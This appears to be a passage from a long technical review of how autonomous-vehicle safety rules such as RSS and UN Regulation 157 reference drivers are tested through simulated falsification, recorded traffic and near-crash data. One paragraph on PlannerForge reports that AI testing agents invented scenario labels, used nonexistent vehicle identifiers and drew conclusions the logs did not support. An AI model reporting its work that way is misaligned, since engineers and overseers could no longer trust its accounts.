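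A critic can also challenge the broader claim that RSS is both safe and useful. Koopman and colleagues' table shows that it cannot be both with a single set of values meant to cover dry roads and ice at motorway speed. The claim might hold with separate regions, but outsiders cannot check it until the developer publishes the regions, the limits in each, and how often its cars choose the wrong region.

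## Searching for failures in simulation

A critic who suspects that a safety rule fails in some situations, but does not know which, can use falsification software to search for them. The software runs hundreds or thousands of simulated drives, changes the traffic each time, and concentrates on the drives that come closest to breaking the rule. Researchers have used it on RSS and on complete driving systems. The hard part is often working out whether a failed run shows a fault in the rule, the car's software or the simulation.

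### How falsification works

The tester starts with a family of scenarios, such as a car cutting in ahead of the AV, and describes it with parameters like the speeds, the gap and the weather. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, automate the remaining steps in a loop. A program picks a value for each parameter, a simulator runs the drive, and a monitor checks the recording against the safety rule. The program then uses the result to choose the next values.

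The monitor needs the rule as a precise formula. Many researchers use signal temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary inequalities. Such a formula gives each run a score as well as a pass or fail. The score is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke the rule, and its size shows by how much.

Suppose an AV is travelling at 25 metres per second when a car moving at a steady 15 metres per second cuts in ahead. The rule is that the gap must always be at least 2 metres, so the score is

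$$\min_t\,(\text{gap}(t) - 2)$$

The AV takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 metres before it brakes, and by another 8.3 metres before its speed matches the other car's. Three runs give these scores:

| Gap at the cut-in | Smallest gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.7 m | +19.7 |
| 30 m | 11.7 m | +9.7 |
| 20 m | 1.7 m | −0.3 |

The score falls as the gap gets shorter, so the optimiser tries even shorter gaps, and at 15 metres the AV hits the other car. Anyone could find this collision by hand when only the gap varies, but not when a dozen parameters vary at once.

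An unconstrained optimiser will keep reducing the gap until it reaches 5 metres. No driver could avoid that crash by braking, because even a car braking at 1g with no delay would need 5.1 metres to lose the extra speed.

An optimiser also has to avoid searching only where it has already succeeded. Viswanadha and colleagues divide the range of each parameter into equal buckets and draw the next value from the bucket with the highest

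$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of runs from bucket $j$ that broke the rule, $T_j$ is the number of runs from that bucket, and $t$ is the total number of runs so far. The first term favours buckets that have produced failures, and the second favours those the program has hardly tried.

The way the tester writes the rule can determine whether a search finds any failures. In one experiment, a simulated car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other cars at a junction. An older search method found no failures when only a run that broke all five limits counted as one. A search that scored each limit separately and ranked the limits by importance found a run that broke all five.

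### What a failed run is evidence of

A run can turn out badly in four ways:

- **The car breaks the rule.** This counts against the vehicle, whether or not it crashes.
- **The car keeps the rule and still crashes.** The model may have a hole in it.
- **The rule forbids harmless driving.** The model is not permissive enough.
- **Nobody could have avoided the crash.** This counts against neither the vehicle nor the model.

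A simulation result counts against the model only if a car that follows the model crashes or the model forbids harmless driving. For RSS, such a crash counts only if every other driver also followed the rules and the proof's assumptions held.

The monitor's verdict also depends on which rules it includes. In the cut-in example, the RSS safe gap is about 61 metres with Koopman and colleagues' values, so the other car cut in too close in every run. Because the lateral distance became unsafe last, the basic RSS rules require only that the AV not move sideways towards the other car. Only the fifth rule, on avoiding crashes, requires the AV to brake. A monitor without that rule would therefore report that an AV had complied if it drove straight on and hit the other car, even when a quicker response would have prevented the crash.

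### Monitoring RSS over time

In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos expressed the RSS rules for motorways in signal temporal logic. They adapted a formula that Hekmatnejad and others had used in 2019 to monitor recorded traffic from CommonRoad, a public library of driving scenarios. The formula checks that the car makes its proper response from the moment a situation becomes dangerous until it is safe again.

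They simulated a straight three-lane motorway with one automated car and two others that manoeuvred at random. In each of 1,000 ten-second runs, they checked the RSS formula and a simpler rule that the car must not come within a set distance of the others. Under the simpler rule, any closer approach counts as a collision, even without contact.

| | Kept its distance | Came too close |
|---|---|---|
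| Kept RSS | 387 | 384 |
| Broke RSS | 19 | 210 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wanted good tests for driving software, so they discarded the 384 runs in which the car followed RSS but came too close. A reviewer of RSS itself would want to study those runs. In some, the other cars may have been at fault, or the vehicles may have started too close together for any of them to avoid the danger. In others, the car may have broken RSS's fifth rule, which the formula leaves out. The study does not separate these possibilities, so the 384 runs cannot show whether RSS is flawed.

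The parameter values add to the doubt. Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose them for demonstration and warn that they may be unrealistic. As printed, the front car brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² and the rear car at no less than 4 m/s², the combination for which the original safe-distance formula fails. When both cars travel at 25 m/s, the formula gives a safe gap of 0 metres, so the monitor would accept them driving bumper to bumper.

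The 19 runs that broke RSS without a close approach are also ambiguous. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider them potentially dangerous, but some could be harmless driving that RSS forbids. The breakdown of all 229 breaches is more useful to an engineer. The worst violation concerned sideways distance or movement in 158 of them, and distance, acceleration or braking along the lane in the other 71.

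When an optimiser searched for close approaches, the share of runs that came too close was 98 per cent, up from 59 per cent with random sampling, and the share that broke RSS rose from 23 to 59 per cent. But when the optimiser searched for RSS violations directly, only 58 of 350 runs, or about 17 per cent, broke the rules, a smaller share than with random sampling. A guided search is therefore not always more efficient, and a tester should compare it with random runs.

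### Looking for the likeliest crash

A likely collision matters more than one that requires a rare combination of events, such as a pedestrian sprinting while three sensors fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method for finding the most probable sequence of events that leads to a failure. The method treats traffic as a player in a game and searches using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The tester does not need to see inside the system. Lee first applied the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, and also described a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit comparing two software releases.

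*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning produced failures that were more likely to occur than those from an older tree search, with less computation. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) then examined what kinds of failure the method found.

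In one test, a simulated car approaches a crossing, and the search program controls a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The program loses points for each unlikely action. If the run ends without a collision, it loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. With this scoring, most of the crashes it found were not the car's fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car.

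Corso and colleagues changed the rewards so that a crash counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run. The car behaved improperly in every crash the program then found, and in most of them it did so for over a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked in front of it. Engineers can act on that result, but they learn little about the software from a crash in which a pedestrian walks into a passing car.

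This approach assumes that RSS assigns responsibility correctly, so it cannot find a fault in RSS. Corso and colleagues show one simulated car that brakes strongly and obeys RSS at every step but still hits a pedestrian with its front corner. Their revised search would ignore that crash. To test RSS itself, a reviewer would have to reverse the reward and look for crashes in which everyone followed the rules. The theorem-prover results rule out such crashes in a single lane, under the model's assumptions. The search would be more useful for sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, where computer-checked proofs cover little or nothing.

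### Tests of Baidu's Apollo

Open-source driving software lets outsiders test something closer to a real product. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, tested version 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo. They described ten traffic situations in Scenic, a programming language in which one short program defines a family of scenarios. VerifAI chose the values for each scenario and checked the results. They ran each situation for 30 minutes with a method that spreads its samples evenly and for another 30 with the bucket method.

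The monitor checked that the centre of the car stayed more than 5 metres from the centre of any other vehicle. It also checked time to collision, progress and lane position, but it did not use RSS. For half of the situations, the table shows how often Apollo broke the 5-metre rule.

| Situation | Even sampling | Bucket method |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 9 of 56 | 11 of 53 |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 54 of 61 | 50 of 60 |
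| Parallel parking between cars | 51 of 51 | 52 of 52 |
| Turning left as a pedestrian crosses | 5 of 60 | 0 of 58 |
| Crossing a junction as an oncoming car turns | 0 of 61 | 0 of 58 |

Some of the failures were serious. Apollo ran into the back of the car it was following, did not respond to pedestrians that its own display showed, and stopped well beyond the line at junctions. These are faults in one version of one vehicle's software, so they don't show whether RSS is sound.

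The parking violations occurred because the rule forbids some harmless driving. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have their centres less than 5 metres apart, so a car cannot park between others, or even drive past one, without breaking the rule. A total count of violations would therefore make Apollo look worse than it was.

Another study of the same software, *scenoRITA* (2021), ran 31,413 virtual tests. It searched for as many distinct safety and comfort violations as possible using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful scenarios. Apollo has changed since then, so both studies are better evidence about the methods than about Baidu's current software.

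### What a clean search leaves open

The left turn shows that a search can miss failures. Sampling evenly found five close approaches to the pedestrian or another road user, but the bucket method found none in almost as many runs.

A coverage measure can help detect this. Viswanadha and colleagues imagine a ball around each tested point in the parameter space and calculate how large the balls must be to fill it. A smaller radius means fewer untested areas. For the left turn, the radius was 8.1 with even sampling and 31.1 with the bucket method. But the measure applies to only some of the parameters, and it cannot detect a scenario that nobody thought to include.

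A clean result also leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. Apollo had no violations in 61 evenly spread runs at the junction with the oncoming car. If those runs are treated as a random sample, they are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent. A tester needs four times as many runs to halve the width of the interval around the estimated rate. In separate work on parallel falsification, Viswanadha and colleagues ran five simulators at once and obtained intervals 44 to 61 per cent as wide as those from one simulator in the same time.

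A simulation run may also end without a failure because the car hardly drove. Apollo often stopped at a stop sign and did not complete its turn, and a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. The progress rule required the car to move only 11 metres, so it would not catch every such case.

### Ruling out impossible opponents

A search can produce a crash by making the other car do something no real car could, or by leaving the AV no time to respond. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how common such crashes are. They replayed each simulated crash with the other car on the same path, but replaced the AV with a reference driver model that simulates an attentive human. If the reference driver avoided the crash, they attributed it to the AV.

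The researchers compared their generator, CARS, with two earlier ones, STRIVE and SafeSim, and with a rule-based method that steers the opponent into the AV's path. The last column of the table gives the average share of each run in which the opponent exceeded limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

| Generator | Crashes the main reference driver avoids | Crashes RSS braking avoids | Implausible motion |
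|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Rule-based | 21.1% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

More than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes are useless as evidence against the AV, so a crash count from a search that doesn't check for such crashes means very little.

A car braking as RSS prescribes would have avoided 97.1 per cent of the crashes in the CARS results, more than either of the two human reference models. But Xiao and colleagues also show a crash that both human models would have avoided but RSS braking would not. This crash would meet Mobileye's 2023 challenge if handling a scenario means avoiding a crash that a careful person would avoid. It does not refute the claim that an RSS-compliant car never causes a crash, because the opponent was trying to cause one. Different RSS parameters might reverse the result.

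The check works best when one car follows another, because the reference drivers can brake but not steer. At roundabouts, the main reference driver avoided only 57.5 per cent of the crashes. Xiao and colleagues used one opponent at a time and did not include pedestrians or cyclists.

*ScenePilot* excludes impossible scenarios during the search. It replaces the cautious RSS distances with ones based on the limits of physics, then looks for situations that a car could physically survive but the tested software does not. Using the ordinary RSS distances to decide what was survivable would have excluded many difficult but manageable situations.

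### Language models as scenario writers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write the scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) converts crash reports into Scenic programs and uses them to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In most cases, its automatic monitor found as many violations as human assessors expected, including red-light and right-of-way offences.

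*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) divides similar work among three AI agents, which summarise a record, turn it into a scenario and adjust the result. The first agent also changes or replaces events that the simulator cannot reproduce. The test can then run, but the car may face a situation that is easier than the one in the record, or different in other ways.

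Language models also make mistakes that a conventional search program would not. In *PlannerForge* (2026), agents that test driving software invented scenario labels, used vehicle identifiers that did not exist and drew conclusions that the simulation logs did not support. The system runs most outputs through automatic checks before accepting them, but it does not score the agents' analysis of why a car failed. The other vehicles in its simulations follow fixed paths and do not react to the car under test. *PlannerForge* leaves the search for failures in reactive traffic to future work. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a student and a teacher model to search for collisions in such traffic.

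Strict checking can make the method reliable. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model writes only a draft formula. Conventional software checks the draft, works out which vehicle each part of the formula may control, and monitors the simulation. Independent checks found 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid. The method produced valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 NHTSA crash types that the public data could represent. The order of the steps mattered, because when the software no longer planned the attack before the AV's response, 41 per cent of the cut-ins became collisions with a car that had not reacted.

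Language models can also help after a search has found a failure. Engineers want several versions of the failure to check whether a repair fixes its cause or just one scene. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to change the traffic, route and weather while trying to preserve the original cause. By a strict measure, the method preserved the cause 6.7 percentage points more often, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A looser measure that included borderline cases showed a statistically significant gain of 10.6 points.

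### Tests of end-to-end systems

Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that they are trained as a single system to turn camera images into a driving path. They have no written driving rules to inspect, which makes testing more important. *RiskStage* (2026) generated dangerous versions of recorded city drives and tested two end-to-end research systems, UniAD and VAD, on them. Each planned a path that hit another road user in about a fifth of the dangerous cases.

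Training on more of the generated scenes helped only modestly. Across the training mixtures, UniAD's collision rate ranged from 16.9 to 19.5 per cent and VAD's from 19.5 to 21.4 per cent. These tests compared a three-second plan with the movements of other road users, who could not respond to it. A second set of tests let the car drive through the scene but covered only ten scenarios.

*RiskStage* selected scenes for their danger, so its figure of a fifth does not estimate how often such a car would crash on the road. It also does not show that a careful driver would have done better. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* gives stronger evidence on that point because it found that learned planners failed in scenarios where failure was avoidable. Further training on those scenarios lowered the failure rate.

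### Whether the simulator is right

A crash in simulation may be caused by the simulator itself. In the Apollo tests, the software sometimes failed to send its route request through the programming interface, so the car barely moved. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues added the progress rule partly to catch this failure, which could otherwise have been mistaken for cautious driving.

Strauss and Mitsch connect simulation to their formal proof of RSS with a monitor that checks whether the simulated cars move as the proof assumes. If they don't, the proof doesn't apply to that run. If someone tests a version of the rules before proving it, a counterexample in the generated code is also a counterexample to the formal rules.

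A test track uses real tyres, sensors and computers, but each run takes far more time and money than a simulated one. Testers can use simulation to choose which runs to try on the track. It makes sense to repeat some of the simulated runs the car passed, as well as those it failed. If the car fails in simulation but passes on the track, the simulator may have modelled its brakes or sensors incorrectly. If it passes in simulation but fails on the track, the simulator has missed a danger, and other clean results become less convincing.

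### The RSS library that outsiders can run

Intel's *ad-rss-lib*, the open-source version of RSS, lets anyone test the rules without coding them from scratch. The program takes a list of nearby road users, checks each one against the car and returns limits on acceleration along and across the lane. It covers multi-lane roads, most junctions, unstructured roads and pedestrians.

The library omits the fourth and fifth RSS rules, which cover hidden road users and evasive manoeuvres. Some of the strongest objections to the model concern these rules, including the case of the child behind the parked car. An outsider can't test Mobileye's answer to those objections by running this software.

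Intel archived the project on 7 August 2025 and no longer maintains it. This was sudden, since PyPI's *recent updates for ad-rss-map-integration* (2025), a release feed for Python software, lists version 5.0.0 of a companion package on 9 July, less than a month earlier. The code remains public under an open-source licence, so others can copy it and continue the work, but a critic who finds an error can no longer get Intel to correct the original.

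The easiest way to try the RSS library is in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's *RSS* documentation lists support for version 4.2.0 of the library, and only on Linux. CARLA supplies the true positions of all road users, so a test leaves out perception errors. A separate component applies the RSS limits to the car's throttle, brakes and steering, but according to the documentation, the car may not achieve the acceleration that RSS requires. If the car crashes, a reviewer must check whether it braked as instructed before blaming the rules.

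### Mobileye's in-house search

Mobileye has its own tools for finding failures in the part of the car that the public library leaves out. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (May 2026) introduced Meteor, a group of AI agents that searches millions of hours of recorded driving, and Genario, which generates realistic video of rare situations. The company describes both as proprietary.

Meteor starts with a failure, such as an obstacle the car did not detect, and suggests a cause. In one example, it suggests that the driving system overlooks small, low objects that blend into the road. Meteor then searches the recordings for similar scenes and tests the driving system on them. If the system performs significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the scenes to the engineers' training software. Genario adds variations with different objects, lighting and weather.

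Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe this as a game between the driving system and an adversary:

$$\min_\theta \max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a type of scenario that Meteor can describe, and $G(s)$ produces examples of it. The term $\ell$ measures the error of the driving system $f$, whose settings are $\theta$. The adversary searches for the type with the highest average error, and training is then meant to reduce that error. This resembles falsification, except that the failure has to recur across many versions of the scene.

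They built it because fleet statistics can hide serious faults. They concede that a good average is necessary but not sufficient. Their example is a motorcyclist lying in the road, a case so rare that a car could fail every time and still have an acceptable average time between failures. An outside reviewer with only crash totals would miss the same fault.

Requiring failures to recur keeps mislabelled images and freak events out of the training data. It also makes the search less complete as a safety check. Mobileye excludes events it regards as practically unrepeatable, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one the agent can name. The search could therefore miss a recurring failure that the agent cannot put into words.

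Neither publication states how many types of failure Meteor has found, how often Mobileye's cars failed in each, or how much retraining helped. The example scenes show that the tools can find unusual hazards, but they don't show how safely the cars now handle them. Outsiders cannot run the search because they lack Mobileye's driving software and recordings.

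## Testing regulators' reference drivers on recorded traffic

Regulators also use reference drivers like those Xiao and colleagues used to sort simulated crashes. UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021, covers systems that drive a car on a motorway while a person sits ready to take over. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable crash, and a crash counts as preventable if a "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided it. The regulation simulates that driver with published formulas, which outsiders can test just as they test RSS.

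UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, offers two simulated drivers as guidance in the 2023 text. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Both drivers can brake but not steer. The text does not specify which one takes precedence when their results differ.

### The two simulated drivers

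The older model is a reaction-time driver. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Anything less counts as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774g, or about 7.6 m/s².

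When the car ahead brakes, the 0.4 seconds start once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². Wang, Guo and colleagues report in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) that the model's parameters come from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers.

Suppose an AV is travelling at 25 metres per second and a car at 15 metres per second starts to cut in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the simulated driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres before the speeds match. If the gap was less than about 21 metres when the other car left its wandering zone, the simulated driver may hit it, and the model classes such a crash as unpreventable.

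The newer model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from researchers at the European Commission. It first checks whether the other car is moving sideways fast enough to reach the AV's path before the AV has gone past:

$$\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{v_{\text{lat}}} < \frac{d_{\text{lon}} + L_{\text{ego}} + L_{\text{other}}}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{other}}} + 0.1$$

Here $d_{\text{lat}}$ and $d_{\text{lon}}$ are the distances between the cars across and along the lane, $v_{\text{lat}}$ is the other car's sideways speed, and $L$ is the length of each car. The remaining speeds are along the lane.

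If this condition holds, the model calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score (PFS) resembles the RSS safe distance. It measures how hard the AV would have to brake to stop in time if the other car braked at 7 m/s². The score is 0 if comfortable braking of 4 m/s² would be enough and 1 if even 6 m/s² would not be, with small margins. The critical score (CFS) assumes instead that the other car holds its speed, and rises above 0 when comfortable braking can no longer prevent a collision. After a delay of 0.75 seconds, the driver brakes at

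$$b = \begin{cases} 4 \times \text{PFS} & \text{if CFS} = 0 \\ 4 + 2 \times \text{CFS} & \text{if CFS} > 0 \end{cases}$$

in m/s². "Fuzzy" refers to these graded scores, which replace a single line between safe and unsafe.

At the speeds in the example, the Fuzzy Safety Model can brake gently at a gap of 85 metres. Its braking reaches 4 m/s² at 57 metres and exceeds that only below 20 metres, the distance at which the reaction-time driver first considers braking. The sideways check does little to prevent braking at long range. With cars 5 metres long and 1.6 metres apart sideways, a drift of 17 centimetres per second is enough to trigger braking at 85 metres.

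### What a wrong benchmark does

A simulated driver that reacts too slowly crashes in situations where a good driver would not. The regulator then excuses an AV that crashes in the same situations.

A reference driver that reacts too early makes the test too strict. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes a car that drifts slightly within its lane, then suddenly cuts in a second or two later. A model that brakes at the drift avoids the crash, but a careful person might have ignored the drift and been unable to stop in time. An AV that performs as well as that person would fail the test.

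Both models also define competence narrowly. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AV that parks across two spaces without hitting anything, which people would not call competent.

### RSS beside the reference drivers

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared RSS with both simulated drivers and with a simpler formula from the regulation's main text. That formula requires an AV to avoid a car cutting in if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

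$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the AV must avoid the crash if the gap is more than about 12 metres.

The researchers ran all four models on the highD motorway recordings. They picked out 99 severe cut-ins, which the human drivers had all survived, and 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes. If a model braked for the other car in one of those pairs, that was a false alarm.

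| Model | Crashes in 99 cut-ins | False alarms in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Main-text formula | 14 | 0 |
| Reaction-time driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the formula or the reaction-time driver crashed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had seen the cut-ins coming and slowed down early. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash because they also anticipate cut-ins.

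RSS had far fewer false alarms than the Fuzzy Safety Model, but it braked much harder when it had one, because it has no setting between normal driving and a full response. In one case it cut the car's speed by 25 metres per second. Mattas and colleagues think the Fuzzy Safety Model's frequent, gentle braking is closer to what people do.

They also designed the Fuzzy Safety Model, so their choices deserve scrutiny. Their RSS parameters give a safe gap of about 29 metres when both cars travel at 25 metres per second, compared with 40 to 89 metres for the published values discussed earlier. Longer gaps would probably have produced more false alarms.

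Their description of the reaction-time driver also differs from the 2023 text. They say the driver perceives a cut-in only after the other car has moved 0.72 metres beyond its wandering zone. The regulation instead sets this distance by multiplying the car's sideways speed by 0.4 seconds, which gives 0.72 metres only at 1.8 metres per second. A car drifting at 0.5 metres per second takes 1.44 seconds to move 0.72 metres. If the simulation used the fixed distance, the driver perceived such cut-ins about a second too late, which may have caused some of the nine crashes.

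One simulated result looks like the counterexample Mobileye asked for. A slow car close ahead in the next lane drifts towards the AV's lane. An AV that holds its speed passes the other car before it enters the lane. The RSS car brakes, so it has not yet passed when the other car moves over, and they collide. None of the other three models crashed in these cases.

This does not refute the claim that an RSS car never causes a crash, because the other driver moved into an occupied space. The braking may also come from how Mattas and colleagues simulated RSS, because their version brakes automatically if the sideways distance stays unsafe. In RSS itself, only the fifth rule could require braking here, but not when braking would lead to a crash. An AV that braked automatically would still fail Mobileye's 2023 test if "handling" a scenario in that test means avoiding a crash.

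### Thirty-eight near-crashes

The highD recordings show mostly routine driving. Olleja and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Leeds, wanted to know how the two simulated drivers perform in emergencies. They knew of no earlier test of either one on crashes or near-crashes.

Olleja and colleagues used SHRP2, an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their daily routes for up to three years. A search of its database produced 685 cut-ins, only three of which were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 near-crashes and kept 51. It dropped cases in which the driver was distracted or steered out of danger, as well as cases with very slow traffic, curved roads or poor data. Olleja and colleagues excluded another 13 because the video or the start of braking was unclear, which left 38.

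For each event, they traced the other car's path by marking its position in the video. They then deleted the human driver's response from the moment the driver's car began to slow at 0.2 m/s², and let that car continue at a constant speed until the simulated driver braked. The other car always followed its recorded path. With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Reaction-time driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
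|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing | – | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The reaction-time driver braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events. All three of its crashes involved a car moving sideways relatively fast, because it always brakes 1.15 seconds after the car leaves its wandering zone, whereas people react faster when a situation is more urgent. A 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.475 metres from the lane marking when it leaves that zone. If it drifts at 0.4 metres per second, it has just about reached the marking when the simulated driver brakes. At 1.5 metres per second, it is already 1.25 metres into the AV's lane.

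The Fuzzy Safety Model braked earlier than the human in 28 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five of them. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the reaction-time driver is "neither competent nor careful" and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

### How far near-crashes can be trusted

The finding that the reaction-time driver fell short of the human drivers is convincing because those humans were not exceptional drivers. Two-thirds of them were under 35, a much larger share than among American drivers generally, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. A benchmark for competent driving should at least match them.

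The size of the shortfall is much less certain. Three crashes in 24 dangerous events are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 32 per cent. Because the sample consists of near-crashes, every human driver in it avoided a crash by definition, some perhaps by luck, and a model could only match them or do worse. The half-second delay may also be slightly overstated, because a car can decelerate at 0.2 m/s² when its driver lifts off the accelerator without braking.

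The Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking is harder to judge. The test would be unfair to an AV if the model avoided crashes that good drivers cannot, and near-crashes cannot show whether it would. Olleja and colleagues therefore recommend testing reference drivers on real crashes as well.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by using near-crashes. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) points out that the car in front may behave in much the same way in crashes and near-crashes. Whether the cars collide can depend on how quickly and how hard the driver behind brakes. The study adds near-crashes to a set of crashes only if they resemble one of the crashes, and weights them so that they do not distort the overall pattern.

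SHRP2 identified emergencies mainly by sudden movements of the car, such as hard braking, so it could miss a driver who did not react at all. The 38 events include no pedestrians, obstacles revealed by a lane change or successful swerves. They also provide no evidence about mistakes that only an AV would make, such as failing to recognise an unusual vehicle.

### Recorded traffic and its simplified copy

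Even a realistic reference driver gives wrong results if the test scenarios are unrealistic. Regulation 157 describes each scenario with a few numbers. In a cut-in, for example, the other car holds a constant speed and moves sideways at a constant rate. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) checked whether such simplifications change the result.

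The two researchers work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 lane changes that revealed a slower vehicle, and 482 cases of braking from the highD recordings. Because the original drives had ended safely, they ran each one with ten different starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. They used the same four models as Mattas and colleagues. On the recorded movements, the models had these numbers of collisions:

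| Situation | Runs | Main-text formula | Reaction-time driver | RSS | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 3,620 | 349 | 538 | 266 | 387 |
| Car ahead changes lane | 8,190 | 195 | 65 | 21 | 23 |
| Car ahead brakes | 4,820 | 2,202 | 1,303 | 6 | 15 |

RSS crashed least often in all three situations, but the last row exaggerates its lead. The main-text formula applies only to cut-ins. The study's reaction-time driver waits for a low time to collision, whereas the regulation's driver starts reacting when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s². The regulation's driver also starts 2 seconds behind, while most of these runs began closer.

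De Gelder and Op den Camp then repeated the runs with simplified scenarios and counted how often the outcome changed. They combined two measures. Recall is the share of failures in recorded traffic that also occur in the simplified version, and precision is the share of failures in the simplified version that also occur in recorded traffic. Suppose 100 recorded runs fail, and the simplified version reproduces 60 of those failures and adds 20 false ones. Recall is then 60 per cent and precision 75 per cent. The combined score, called F1, is

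$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The regulation's way of describing a braking car did poorly, mainly because it missed failures. It replaces the car's actual braking with an average. If a car slows by 2 m/s over two seconds and then by 8 m/s in the next second, the regulation treats it as braking at a steady 3.3 m/s², which is much easier to follow safely. An AV could therefore pass the simplified test and fail in the traffic the test represents.

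For cut-ins, including the other car's acceleration improved the match. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made the match worse, because it left the AV less time to react and produced false failures. A statistical method that compressed each recorded movement into four or five numbers generally worked best for cut-ins, but those numbers have no simple physical meaning. Using more numbers also makes it harder to estimate how common each scenario is and to test the full range of scenarios.

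The best simplified description of recorded traffic depended on the situation, the driver model and what counted as a failure, so no single description will suit every AV. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the description chosen. They also suggest replaying some recorded traffic unchanged to check whether the simplified tests miss failures.

### Waymo's attentive driver

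Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published its own reference driver, called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. Olleja and colleagues describe it as a model based on surprise. The simulated driver has an expectation of how the surrounding traffic will behave, and responds after seeing enough to abandon it. It should therefore respond faster to a car that swerves across quickly than to one that drifts, a difference missing from the reaction-time driver.

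This approach has some outside support. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications on models in which evidence builds up until a road user acts. Several comparisons suggested that such models predict response times better than fixed delays do, though they did not consistently beat other kinds of model. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data. The review includes a 2024 paper by Engström and colleagues, apparently the one that presents Waymo's model, and notes that that paper's evaluation used a simplified form of the theory.

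This evidence concerns the theory more than NIEON as a benchmark. Olleja and colleagues recommend that regulators consider NIEON, but they did not run it on their 38 near-crashes. That test would show whether NIEON brakes in time in the three events where the reaction-time driver did not. It would be useful for someone outside Waymo to run it, because a company that writes its own benchmark benefits if the simulated human is slow.

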